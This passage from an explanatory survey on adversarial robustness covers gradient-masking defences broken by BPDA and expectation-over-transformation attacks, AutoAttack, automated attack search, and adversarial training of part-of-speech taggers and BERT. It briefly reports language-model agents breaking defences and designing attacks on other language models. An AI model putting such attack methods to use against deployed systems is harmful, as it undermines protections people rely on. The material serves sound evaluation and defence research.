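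The attacker's answer is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker leaves the forward pass alone and, only in the backward pass that computes the gradient, replaces the awkward operation with a smooth function that resembles it. For thermometer encoding, a ramp takes the place of each jump. Other defences clean the image with a filter g, such as JPEG compression, before the classifier f receives it. The filter's output is close to its input, so the attacker can treat the filter as if it did nothing:

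$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the image produced by the defence's cleaning step, then uses that gradient to alter the original image. Each gradient is slightly wrong because it leaves out the cleaning step, so the attack usually needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues also tried replacing the cleaning step with a substitute in both the forward and backward passes, which made the attack far weaker against one defence and useless against another.

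Stochastic gradients occur when the defence uses randomness, for instance by resizing and padding each image at random. A gradient computed for one random draw shows how to fool that draw, and the next draw is different. The remedy is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several draws t₁, …, t_k:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

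When the resizing defence was introduced, its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack over many random patterns as computationally impossible. Using expectation over transformation (EOT), Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an image as fooling the model only if the model misclassified it in all ten trials.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations. Some defences run an optimisation loop that moves each image towards the nearest ordinary-looking one before classifying it. If each of 200 iterations shrinks the gradient by a tenth, less than a billionth of it is left. The attacker can change variables so that the gradient does not have to pass through the loop. They write the image as h(z), where h produces only images that the loop would leave unchanged, and search over z.

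A gradient can also vanish because of the loss function, in which case the attacker needs a different loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct label. Its gradient with respect to the class scores equals the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer (1 for the correct label and 0 for the others). Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined a classifier whose highest score was typically near 0 and whose other scores were near −200. Each of the other classes then has a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. If the highest score belongs to the correct label, the gradient is exactly zero. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it can work with a very small gradient but not with one that is exactly zero.

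Dividing the scores by a large constant lowered this classifier's accuracy from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then wrote a loss based on the classifier's actual decision rule. The classifier turns an image into a list of features and picks the class whose fixed reference point is nearest, so the attack minimised the distance to each wrong class's reference point in turn. This attack lowered accuracy to below 0.5%.

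### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues' attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the other partly, under the threat models in the original papers.

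| Defence | Dataset | Limit | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 0% |
| Detection by distance to neighbouring inputs | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 5% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the image | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ2, scaled) | 0% |
| Switching off parts of the network at random | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 per pixel | 0% |
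| PixelDefend (moves the image towards likely images) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (replaces the image with a generated one) | MNIST | 0.005 (ℓ2, scaled) | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 per pixel | 15% |

The limit of 0.031 is the commonly used 8/255, rounded. Handwritten digits are easier to classify than CIFAR-10 images, so Defense-GAN's 55% on digits is not a better result than 47% on CIFAR-10.

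Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness claimed for the two defences without masked gradients, both of which used adversarial training. One of these, cascade adversarial training, trains a second model partly on adversarial examples made against a first. The claim for it held up because it was modest, as its designers had already attacked the defence properly and reported 16% accuracy at half the usual perturbation limit, where Mądry and colleagues' method keeps over 70%.

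The 47% for Mądry and colleagues' model is close to their own figure of 45.8% under 20-step PGD, and to the 44.04% that AutoAttack later gave on RobustBench. Different researchers, using different attacks over several years, got results within about three points of each other. Few defences of that period have results this consistent, though a better attack could still exist.

Adding a masking defence to adversarial training can reduce robustness. A version of thermometer encoding trained on adversarial examples, generated by an attack its designers had built for the encoding, had a reported robust accuracy of 80%. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The training attack had been too weak, so the model never trained on the harder examples that BPDA finds. PixelDefend added no robustness when combined with adversarial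 training.

These results follow from the min-max objective. If a new component masks the gradient, the attack used for the inner maximisation fails in both training and testing. The model is then trained on weak adversarial examples and gets a high score on a weak test.

### AutoAttack and the worst result for each image

Adaptive attacks took a lot of expert work. For the 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. In 2020 Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, which needs no tuning because it always runs the same four attacks:

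1. APGD with cross-entropy, a version of PGD that halves its step size during the search according to how the loss is progressing.
2. APGD with the difference of logits ratio, a loss that divides the gap between the correct class's score and the best wrong score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 200 leaves this ratio unchanged, so inflated scores can't hide the gradient.
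3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary instead of the highest loss within the limit.
4. Square Attack, a black-box search that alters random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, so masking them does not stop it.

AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose a model classifies ten clean images correctly, and two attacks fool it on the images marked ✗.

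| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |
| Attack B | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |
| Worst result | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 40% |

Each attack leaves 60% accuracy, and a paper that quotes the stronger of the two reports 60%. A real attacker can try both on every image and keep whichever works, which leaves 40%. If c_a(x) is 1 when the model still classifies image x correctly under attack a, and 0 otherwise, then for n images

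$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \min_a c_a(x)\;\le\;\min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_x c_a(x).$$

The correct measure of robustness is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every attack. How far this combined accuracy falls below the lowest accuracy under any single attack depends on how much the attacks overlap. If two attacks each fool four out of ten images, the combined accuracy is 60% when they fool the same four and 20% when they have none in common. An evaluation therefore gains little from several close relatives of PGD, because they tend to succeed and fail on the same images.

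AutoAttack is much harder to withstand than PGD alone, but it is a fixed attack because Croce and Hein chose its components and settings before any new defence was designed.

### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They selected thirteen defences from recent leading conferences and circumvented every one, using techniques that other researchers had already published. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't show how often defences fail in general, but they did not drop any defence for resisting their attacks. They also contacted the designers of all thirteen. The designers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and the designers of the other did not reply.

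Four of the thirteen defences involved some form of adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 results below are for a limit of 8/255.

| Defence | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Mixup Inference on an adversarially trained model | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, with a separate classifier | 30% | 11% |
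| Asymmetrical adversarial training, detectors only | 55% | 37% |

A k-winners-take-all network keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which outputs are kept, so the loss is flat over small regions and jumps between them. The gradient at any point doesn't reflect these nearby jumps, which the designers intended as a way to stop gradient attacks. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the overall slope by averaging over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step, and 100 such steps fooled the model on almost every image.

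Mixup Inference blends the input with other images, classifies each blend and averages the scores. The original adaptive attack averaged several finished adversarial examples, each produced by an attack that didn't account for the blending. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in the attack, so that each step used a gradient averaged over many blends. Accuracy under this attack was 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% that the underlying adversarially trained model reaches without blending, so nearly all the real robustness came from adversarial training.

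ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its designers tested it with an attack that used BPDA to approximate the gradient through the reconstruction but did not average the gradient over the random deletions. An attack that averaged over 40 deletions reduced accuracy from 50% to 32%, while ordinary adversarial training of the same type of network gives over 40%. Tramèr and colleagues think this is probably because the attack used to train ME-Net had the same weakness as the one used to test it.

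Asymmetrical adversarial training looked the soundest, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to resist attack. It trains one detector per class, and each detector scores how well an image fits its class. In the version without a separate classifier, the highest score determines the prediction. The original attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, but it could do this by raising every detector's score equally, which leaves the prediction unchanged. The new attack targets each of the nine wrong classes in turn, raising its score relative to all the others. This reduced accuracy to 37%, again below that of ordinary adversarial training. Both figures for this defence were measured with it allowed to reject 5% of clean images. Doubling the steps and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only another percentage point, so 37% is probably near the true value.

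None of these additions clearly improved on ordinary adversarial training, and at least three of the five results were worse. Since adversarial training usually provides some robustness, a combined defence can score respectably even if the new component contributes nothing. A fair test has to compare the combined defence with the same network trained with ordinary adversarial training alone.

### Whether a program can design the attack

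Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues automated part of the work in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021). They noticed that experts reuse the same components, and wrote a program that searches through combinations of them: attack algorithms with their settings, loss functions, and changes that make the network easier to attack, such as removing a layer or applying BPDA.

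The program first looks for a version of the network that is easier to attack. It then tries 64 attacks on 100 images, drops the weakest three-quarters, and tests the rest on more images until one remains. It repeats the search on the images where this attack failed, and ends with a sequence of three attacks. An adversarial example counts only if it fools the original network.

Yao and colleagues tested the program on 24 defences. On ten of them it found between 3.0 and 50.8 percentage points more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the other fourteen its results were similar or slightly better. The largest difference was for a defence that rejects suspicious inputs. Its robust accuracy was 77.64% under AutoAttack, 39.54% under a sequence of three attacks the program found, and 26.87% under a sequence of eight. The sequence of eight was also stronger than the attacks the defence's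 designers made by hand, which had reduced robust accuracy to 31.6%.

Five of the 24 defences were leading RobustBench models that had improved adversarial training without adding a new kind of component. The program's search lowered the robust accuracy of other defences by up to 50 points, but its results for these five differed from AutoAttack's by at most 0.08 points. Yao and colleagues say this is because the models contain no special mechanism to exploit and because the search could only use the attacks it had, which in this case were all variants of APGD. A new kind of attack might still do better.

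The program's results depended on how long its attacks could run. An adversarially trained k-winners-take-all model, tested at a perturbation limit of 4/255, kept 63.56% accuracy under the standard search but 17.70% when each attack could run for 30 seconds per image. The program also did not always match expert attacks. It reduced one detector's accuracy to 3.07%, whereas Tramèr and colleagues had reduced it to 0%.

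The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that only part of the process can be automated and that a program could not invent a new attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) contrasts ordinary computer security, where the best attacks come mainly from human ingenuity, with image defences, which simple algorithms such as PGD break far better than a person could. PGD already automates the search for adversarial examples, but the hard part is recognising why that search fails on a new defence.

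Language-model agents, which can read code, write programs and run them, offer a more direct test. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave such agents the code for 51 real defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent had to alter 1,000 images within the limit, and it succeeded if accuracy fell below half the clean accuracy. The agents worked in four stages: running the defence, making it differentiable, attacking it with one gradient step, and extending the attack to many steps.

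The best agent on the real defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. It ran 31 of the 51 correctly, made 22 differentiable, got a one-step attack to work on 13 and broke 11, or about 21%. It broke 54% of the simplified defences. An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the simplified defences but only about 13% of the real ones. Some of the difficulty came from outdated code, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library. Gradient masking also stopped the agents. For one non-differentiable operation, an agent invented a gradient that returned the sum of the pixels, which is useless for finding an adversarial example. When the gradient existed but pointed in the wrong direction, the agents never found the right fix.

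In the later conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) combined several agents and broke 87% of the simplified defences and 37% of the real ones. The language models used for the first version's figures are now well out of date, so both versions probably understate what current agents can do. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) report in *Claudini* that a language-model agent designed attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. These algorithms attacked language models, and it is unclear how well the result would carry over to image classifiers. Even so, the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated now looks too strong.

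*AutoAdvExBench* includes few variants of adversarial training, because an attack on one would probably work on the others. Its success criterion is also better suited to defences that collapse under attack than to ones that are partly robust. For example, Mądry and colleagues' model would narrowly count as unbroken, because its accuracy under AutoAttack is 44.04% and the threshold is 43.57%.

### The size of corrections on the leaderboard

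RobustBench lists a model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any known attack. These are the largest differences between the two on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, along with the original model's accuracy where the defence added a component to an existing model.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to the 73.71% record model | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
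| MeanSparse, added to a 2023 model | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Neural ODE block, added to a 2021 model | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | not applicable |

MeanSparse suppresses small deviations in a trained network's internal features. Combining APGD with BPDA produced the lower figures for it. A neural ODE block computes its output by solving a differential equation, and in this case the successful attack mostly ignored the block. The attackers made APGD examples on the original model, added them to AutoAttack's own, and gained seven points. For k-winners-take-all they used one run of APGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack. (This is a different network from the one that Tramèr and colleagues reduced to 0.16%.)

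In all three cases with an original model for comparison, adding the component appeared to improve robustness by one to five points, but under the stronger attack the combination was less robust than the original. The difference for the record model is only 0.61 points and may mean little, but there is no sign of a lasting benefit.

The largest correction on the leaderboard for an ordinary adversarially trained network is 0.13 points. Most of these networks have the same figure in both columns, although for some this may only mean that nobody has tried a stronger attack.

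### A checklist for robustness claims

Carlini and colleagues published a long checklist for evaluations but warned against following it blindly. A useless defence could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defences, including Mądry and colleagues', fail some. These six questions would have exposed most of the errors described above.

1. **Which loss did the attack use?** A higher loss should always bring the attack closer to success. Yao and colleagues' program chose cross-entropy less often than losses based on the gap between scores, and they warn that training against cross-entropy may not protect a model from attacks that use other losses. The test should therefore include at least one loss that the defender did not use in training.

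2. **Did the attack take enough steps?** Doubling the number should make no difference. Tramèr and colleagues tested a group of networks trained to disagree with one another, which had a reported accuracy of 48% after ten steps at a limit of 0.01. Tripling the step size brought this down to 26%. With 50 steps it was 20% and with 250 it was 10%, after which more steps made no difference.

3. **Did the attack restart from different random points?** Three attempts per image lowered the same model's accuracy from 10% to 7%, and adding a different kind of attack eventually brought it to 0%. For a randomised defence, restarts are no substitute for averaging the gradient at each step.

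4. **Did a black-box attack do worse?** It has less information, so it should. Thermometer encoding's designers reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples made for another model, which was a clear sign of masking. Randomness can also defeat attacks that don't use gradients, so a failed black-box attack on a randomised defence is weak evidence.

5. **Does accuracy fall to the level of guessing as the limit grows?** One defence based on error-correcting codes kept nearly 40% accuracy at a limit of 0.5, enough to turn any image grey. Its designers took the falling curve as evidence against masking, although it should have fallen much further. Tramèr and colleagues later reduced its accuracy at 0.031 from a reported 57% to under 5%.

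6. **Does the final figure use the worst result for each image?** If a paper gives only a separate accuracy for each attack, even the lowest is too high unless that attack also fooled the model on every image where any other attack succeeded.

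## Part-of-speech tagging: training on perturbed word embeddings

Adversarial training needs small changes to the input, but a part-of-speech tagger takes words as input, and a word can't be changed by a small amount. The network receives each word as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, where that word's entry is 1 and the rest are 0. FGSM would change every entry slightly, and the resulting vector would not represent any word.

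Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, moved the perturbation one step further into the network. A language network first looks up each word's embedding, perhaps a few hundred numbers that training adjusts along with the other parameters. These numbers vary continuously, so a program can change them by following a gradient. Miyato and colleagues joined the embeddings of a whole text into one long vector s and added

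$$r=\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad g=\nabla_s L(\theta,s,y).$$

The limit ε now applies to the ℓ2 length of the whole change. Under this limit, the linear approximation to the loss rises most when the change points along the gradient, so words that matter more to the prediction move further. FGSM, by contrast, moves every value by the same amount. If the gradient has length 3 for one word, 4 for another and almost nothing for the rest, its total length is about 5, so the first word moves by about three-fifths of ε and the second by about four-fifths.

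Miyato and colleagues proposed their method purely as regularisation and wrote that it was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary". A perturbed embedding does not correspond to any word, and an attacker who can only submit text has no access to the embeddings.

The classifier was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes a text word by word and keeps a memory of earlier words. Training on perturbed word embeddings reduced its test error on IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, from 7.39% to 6.21%, or 295 fewer mistakes in 25,000 reviews. Error also fell on the four other datasets, by between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points.

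Random noise helped much less, lowering the IMDB error to 7.20%, because its effects on the loss mostly cancel out, as they do with images. The gap was smaller in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018), where a re-implementation had 6.12% error with adversarial perturbations and 6.74% with random ones.

A related method, virtual adversarial training, looks for the perturbation that most changes the model's own prediction, much like the second term of TRADES. It needs no labels, so Miyato and colleagues could also train on 50,000 unlabelled reviews, and error fell to 5.91%. On very short Rotten Tomatoes reviews, however, the virtual method alone raised error from 17.9% to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the large amount of unlabelled text outweighed the few labelled examples, so the model learned to keep its predictions consistent under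 perturbation without learning to make them correct.

### The tagger

Yasunaga, Kasai and Radev (2017), in *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training*, applied the one-step method to a tagger with three parts:

1. A character-level BiLSTM, which is a pair of LSTMs reading in opposite directions, reads the letters of each word. It can pick up clues such as an ending in "-ly", and it gives the tagger something to work with when a word is new.
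2. A word-level BiLSTM reads the whole sentence. Its input for each word is the word's embedding joined to the output of the character-level BiLSTM.
3. A conditional random field (CRF) scores complete sequences of tags. It takes into account how well each tag suits its word and how plausibly each tag follows the one before, and a search called the Viterbi algorithm finds the best sequence.

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the CRF gives to the whole correct sequence, so a single gradient covers every tag in the sentence. The vector s contains all the word embeddings and all the character embeddings. At each training step, the program computes the gradient at s, forms the perturbation η = εg/‖g‖₂, and minimises

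$$\tilde L=\gamma\,L(\theta;s,y)+(1-\gamma)\,L(\theta;s+\eta,y),\qquad \gamma=0.5.$$

This is the equal mix of clean and adversarial loss that Goodfellow and colleagues used on handwritten digits. With a single attack step, training with it takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

Both research teams normalise the embeddings so that each entry has mean 0 and variance 1 over the vocabulary. Otherwise, training could weaken the effect of the perturbation without making the model any more stable. If all the embeddings became ten times larger and the weights applied to them ten times smaller, the predictions would stay the same, but a perturbation of fixed length would have only a tenth of the effect. Yasunaga and colleagues also normalise the baseline model's embeddings to keep the comparison fair.

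### The size of the perturbation

Miyato and colleagues used the same ε for every text in a dataset. An ε of 5, which worked well on IMDB, is about 2% of the length of s for an average review of 239 words with 256-dimensional embeddings. For a 20-word review it would be 7%. Yasunaga and colleagues wanted a limit that suited sentences of any length, so they set

$$\epsilon=\alpha\sqrt D,$$

where D is the number of entries in s. After normalisation each entry's expected square is 1, so the expected squared length of s is D, and its length is about √D. The factor α is therefore the size of the perturbation relative to the input.

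Take a sentence of 20 words and 100 characters. With 100 numbers per word and 30 per character, as in the English tagger,

$$D=20\times100+100\times30=5000,\qquad \sqrt D\approx 71.$$

With α = 0.01, the setting for English newswire, ε is about 0.71. A typical entry changes by only 0.01, although the gradient determines how the perturbation is distributed across the entries.

No other word is likely to lie within that distance. A normalised 100-dimensional word embedding has a length of about 10, so even two very close neighbours, with a cosine similarity of 0.9, are about 4.5 apart. If the whole perturbation went to one word, it would cover less than a sixth of that distance. Multiplying α by five, to the value that Yasunaga and colleagues used for most other languages, raises ε in this example to 3.5, which is still too short. The training thus makes the tagger stable in a small region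 around each sentence, and that region probably contains no other sentence.

They chose α from five values between 0.001 and 0.1 by measuring accuracy on development data separate from the training and test sets. At α = 1, the perturbation would be as large as the input and could change the sentence's meaning.

### Gains in clean accuracy

Yasunaga and colleagues tested the tagger on *Wall Street Journal* articles from the Penn Treebank, the standard English dataset, and on 27 languages from Universal Dependencies, a collection of annotated texts. They counted six of these as low-resource because each had fewer than 60,000 words of training text. They also tried the method on chunking, which groups words into phrases, and on named entity recognition, which marks the names of people, places and organisations. The usual score for these two tasks is F1, which combines the share of the model's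 answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers it finds.

| Test | Baseline | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| English newswire, words | 97.54% | 97.58% |
| English newswire, whole sentences | 59.08% | 59.61% |
| 21 languages with more data, average | 96.45% | 96.65% |
| Six low-resource languages, average | 91.20% | 91.55% |
| Chunking, English (F1) | 95.18 | 95.25 |
| Entity recognition, English (F1) | 91.22 | 91.56 |

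The English gain is tiny, at about 52 more words tagged correctly out of 129,654 in the test set. Yasunaga and colleagues call it statistically significant on a t-test, but they trained each model only three times.

The consistency across languages is better evidence. Accuracy rose in all 27, by between 0.04 points for Italian and 0.86 for Finnish. If the method made no difference and each language were a coin toss, the chance of 27 rises would be one in 134 million. Something in the training helps, but the experiments don't isolate what. They didn't include a model trained with random noise of the same size, as Miyato and colleagues had done. Both models also used a fixed dropout rate of 0.5, whereas Miyato and colleagues had tuned dropout separately for each method, so a better-tuned baseline might have closed some of the gap.

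Yasunaga and colleagues emphasise the low-resource languages, where the average gain was 0.35 percentage points, compared with 0.20 for the others. But taggers for low-resource languages also start with far more errors. Adversarial training removed about 4% of the errors in this group and nearly 6% in the other, so the claim that it especially helps with small datasets depends on measuring gains in percentage points. The Romanian learning curves support this claim better. The loss on development data began to rise after 1,000 iterations without adversarial training, despite the dropout, but kept falling until 2,500 with it.

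The larger rise in sentence-level accuracy is mostly the per-word gain counted differently, because a single wrong tag makes the whole sentence count as wrong. If errors were independent, a tagger that gets 97.54% of words right would tag a 20-word sentence perfectly with probability 0.9754²⁰, or 60.8%. At 97.58% per word, this becomes 61.3%, a rise of half a percentage point, which is almost exactly what Yasunaga and colleagues measured.

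They also passed the tags to parsers, which link each word in a sentence to the word it depends on grammatically. With the Stanford Parser on English, the share of words given both the right link and the right label rose from 89.30% to 89.35%. Perfect tags would have given 90.63%, so the better tagger closed about 4% of the gap. On French, the share rose from 80.36% to 80.55%, about halfway to the 80.75% possible with perfect tags.

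### Unseen words and their neighbours

Yasunaga and colleagues claim in their abstract that adversarial training "boosts tagging accuracy for rare/unseen words". To test this, they sorted the English test words by their frequency in the training text. The last column below gives the change in accuracy as a number of words, which is approximate because the percentages are rounded.

| Occurrences in training | Test words | Baseline | With adversarial training | Change in correct words |
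|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unseen) | 3,240 | 92.25% | 92.01% | −8 |
| 1–10 | 7,687 | 95.36% | 95.52% | +12 |
| 10–100 | 20,908 | 96.03% | 96.10% | +15 |
| Over 100 | 97,819 | 98.19% | 98.23% | +39 |

Accuracy on unseen English words fell, but only by eight words, which is too few to show that the training does harm. On French, accuracy on unseen words rose from 87.64% to 87.92%, a gain of one word out of 356. The body of the paper is more cautious than the abstract and reports no meaningful improvement on unseen words. It suggests that the method helps the tagger learn words it has seen at least a few times, but not infer the tags of words it has never seen.

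Accuracy on rare words rose by 0.16 points in English and 0.83 in French. Rare words accounted for about seven of the eleven additional correct tags in French, but in English most of the additional correct tags were on words that occurred more than 100 times in training.

The claim about unseen words is better supported for their neighbours than for the unseen words themselves. Accuracy on the immediate neighbours of unseen English words rose from 97.76% to 98.06%, a gain of about 19 words out of 6,480, and in French it rose from 95.08% to 95.37%. Yasunaga and colleagues suspect that this comes from perturbing the whole sentence. The tagger has to label each word correctly while the embeddings of the words around it are also slightly perturbed, and an unfamiliar neighbour may have a similar effect. The explanation is plausible, but the analysis uses only the median of the three runs, and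 the French gain amounts to two words.

They also measured the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of words with the same tag. On English, it was 0.422 after ordinary training and 0.424 after adversarial training. Miyato and colleagues had found a clearer effect on film reviews. In their baseline model, "bad" was the third-nearest word to "good", since the two words have the same grammatical role and describe the same nouns. Adversarial training moved "bad" to nineteenth, because the model learns that a small change to an embedding should not reverse the meaning of a review.

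Yasunaga and colleagues report clean accuracy but not robust accuracy. They run no attack on the trained tagger, not even the embedding perturbation used in training. The word "robust" in their title refers to regularisation and to accuracy on unfamiliar but ordinary text.

### Pretrained transformers

The 2017 tagger learned mostly from its labelled sentences. A transformer such as BERT is trained on a huge amount of unlabelled text before it is fine-tuned (trained further on a particular task), so it might benefit less from another regulariser.

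Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, found that it still gained. Their method attacks the embeddings with several PGD steps. As in "free" adversarial training of image classifiers, each backward pass also yields a gradient for the model's parameters. FreeLB saves these parameter gradients, averages them over the K steps, and then makes one update:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\tau\,\frac1K\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,X+\delta_t,\,y).$$

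Here X is the matrix of embeddings, δ_t is the perturbation after t steps, and τ is the learning rate. The model trains on every point along the attack's path, beginning with a random starting point, whereas PGD training uses only the final point.

FreeLB does not normalise the embeddings. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) gives a reason for omitting this step with BERT, whose embedding layer already includes a normalisation. Dropout would normally switch off different parts of the network at each attack step, so Zhu and colleagues kept the same parts switched off throughout an attack. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, this raised accuracy from 87.14% to 88.13%, compared with 85.61% for ordinary fine-tuning.

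GLUE is a set of nine language-understanding tasks, none of which involves tagging words. FreeLB raised the overall GLUE score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4. For RoBERTa-large, a stronger model, the score rose only from 88.5 to 88.8. BERT-base improved by 3.7 points on RTE but by only 0.1 on sentiment, and it got slightly worse at recognising paraphrases.

Zhu and colleagues attacked their models only through the embeddings. A 2,000-step PGD attack raised the loss less on FreeLB models than on ordinary ones in all three tasks they tested. They argue that an attacker who can alter embeddings is "strictly stronger" than one who can alter text, because the embedding attacker can make changes that no text could produce. This would be true if the attacker could move embeddings any distance. With a small limit on that distance, each attacker can make changes that the other can't, since replacing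 a word usually moves its embedding much further than the limit allows.

*Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) compares seven ways of training BERT to classify reviews. Three-step PGD on the embeddings gave the best clean accuracy on both datasets, raising it from 93.49% to 93.80% on IMDB and from 85.27% to 86.59% on a set of shorter reviews. The same models also gained about a point on reviews from a different website, Yelp. Training took about twice as long. However, embedding-trained models were the least robust overall against attacks that replace real words.

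The same study is the closest of these to Yasunaga and colleagues' question, because it also fine-tuned BERT to tag parts of speech in the Penn Treebank, but Altinisik and colleagues wanted to know what individual neurons had learned and don't report the taggers' ordinary accuracy. For each tag, they found the neurons most closely associated with it and checked whether the words that activated those neurons most strongly really had that tag. After adversarial training, the match improved from 2 words in 15 to 6 in 10 for adjectives, but fell from 5 in 5 to none for past-tense verbs. A simple model that used only the ten most informative neurons scored 35.3% with adversarial training and 34.2% without. They take these results as evidence that adversarial training produces more specialised neurons, but with so few words per tag, and no matches left for one tag, the results are a weak basis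 for explaining the gains in accuracy.

Entity recognition is a better guide to what a modern tagger might gain, because the model also has to label every word. In *RanAT4BIE*, Chen, Lv and Su (2025) fine-tuned PubMedBERT, a version of BERT for biomedical text, to find the names of chemicals, diseases and genes. They compared the one-step method of Miyato and colleagues (labelled FGM below) with PGD, FreeLB and SMART, which penalises changes in the model's predictions. The scores are F1.

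| Dataset | Ordinary | FGM | PGD | FreeLB | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5-chem | 93.33 | 93.61 | 93.68 | 93.63 | 93.48 |
| BC5-disease | 85.62 | 85.96 | 85.80 | 85.72 | 85.81 |
| BC2GM | 84.52 | 84.82 | 84.95 | 84.73 | 84.52 |
| NCBI-disease | 87.82 | 88.67 | 88.56 | 88.89 | 88.89 |

The gains are similar to the 0.34 points that Yasunaga and colleagues found for entity recognition in 2017, and additional attack steps bring no consistent benefit. Chen and colleagues also tried skipping the attack on a random half of the batches, which left the average scores almost unchanged and would save up to half the computing. They don't report variation between runs, so differences of a tenth of a point between methods mean little. Their scores on a separate dataset, for relations between chemicals and proteins, are inconsistent between two tables, differing by 1 to 2.5 points. Like Yasunaga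 and colleagues, they call the models more robust without testing them against attacks.

Given these results, a pretrained tagger would probably still gain a few tenths of a point, although none of these studies measured the gain for part-of-speech tagging. The method remains in use for text classification. *Gradient Masters at BLP-2025 Task 1* (2025) describes a Bengali hate speech detector trained with one-step perturbations of the embeddings in every other epoch. Its training weights clean and adversarial loss equally, as the 2017 tagger's did. The designers chose a single step because it took half as long as PGD.

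One-step training can also make a classifier's performance collapse. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025), the score of a BERT classifier of toxic comments fell from 42.7% to 10.9% between the third and fourth epochs, and a RoBERTa classifier collapsed after the first. This resembles the catastrophic overfitting of image classifiers, but the paper attributes it to a few attention heads (the parts of a transformer that relate words to one another) that dominated the gradient.

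Regularisers that take less compute may work as well as adversarial training. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system for judging whether an argument is logically valid even when its content is misleading. In the smaller version of the model, a configuration with FreeLB and one that replaced it with a simple penalty on inconsistent predictions both scored 57.53. The team dropped FreeLB from the larger version to save training time.

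## Whether trained taggers withstand changed words and characters

Yasunaga and colleagues did not test their tagger against an attacker, who would have to change words or letters rather than embeddings. Only one of the studies below attacks a part-of-speech tagger, so there is little direct evidence on how taggers withstand such changes. Most of the other studies attack named entity recognisers, which also label every word.

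### Keeping the correct tags known

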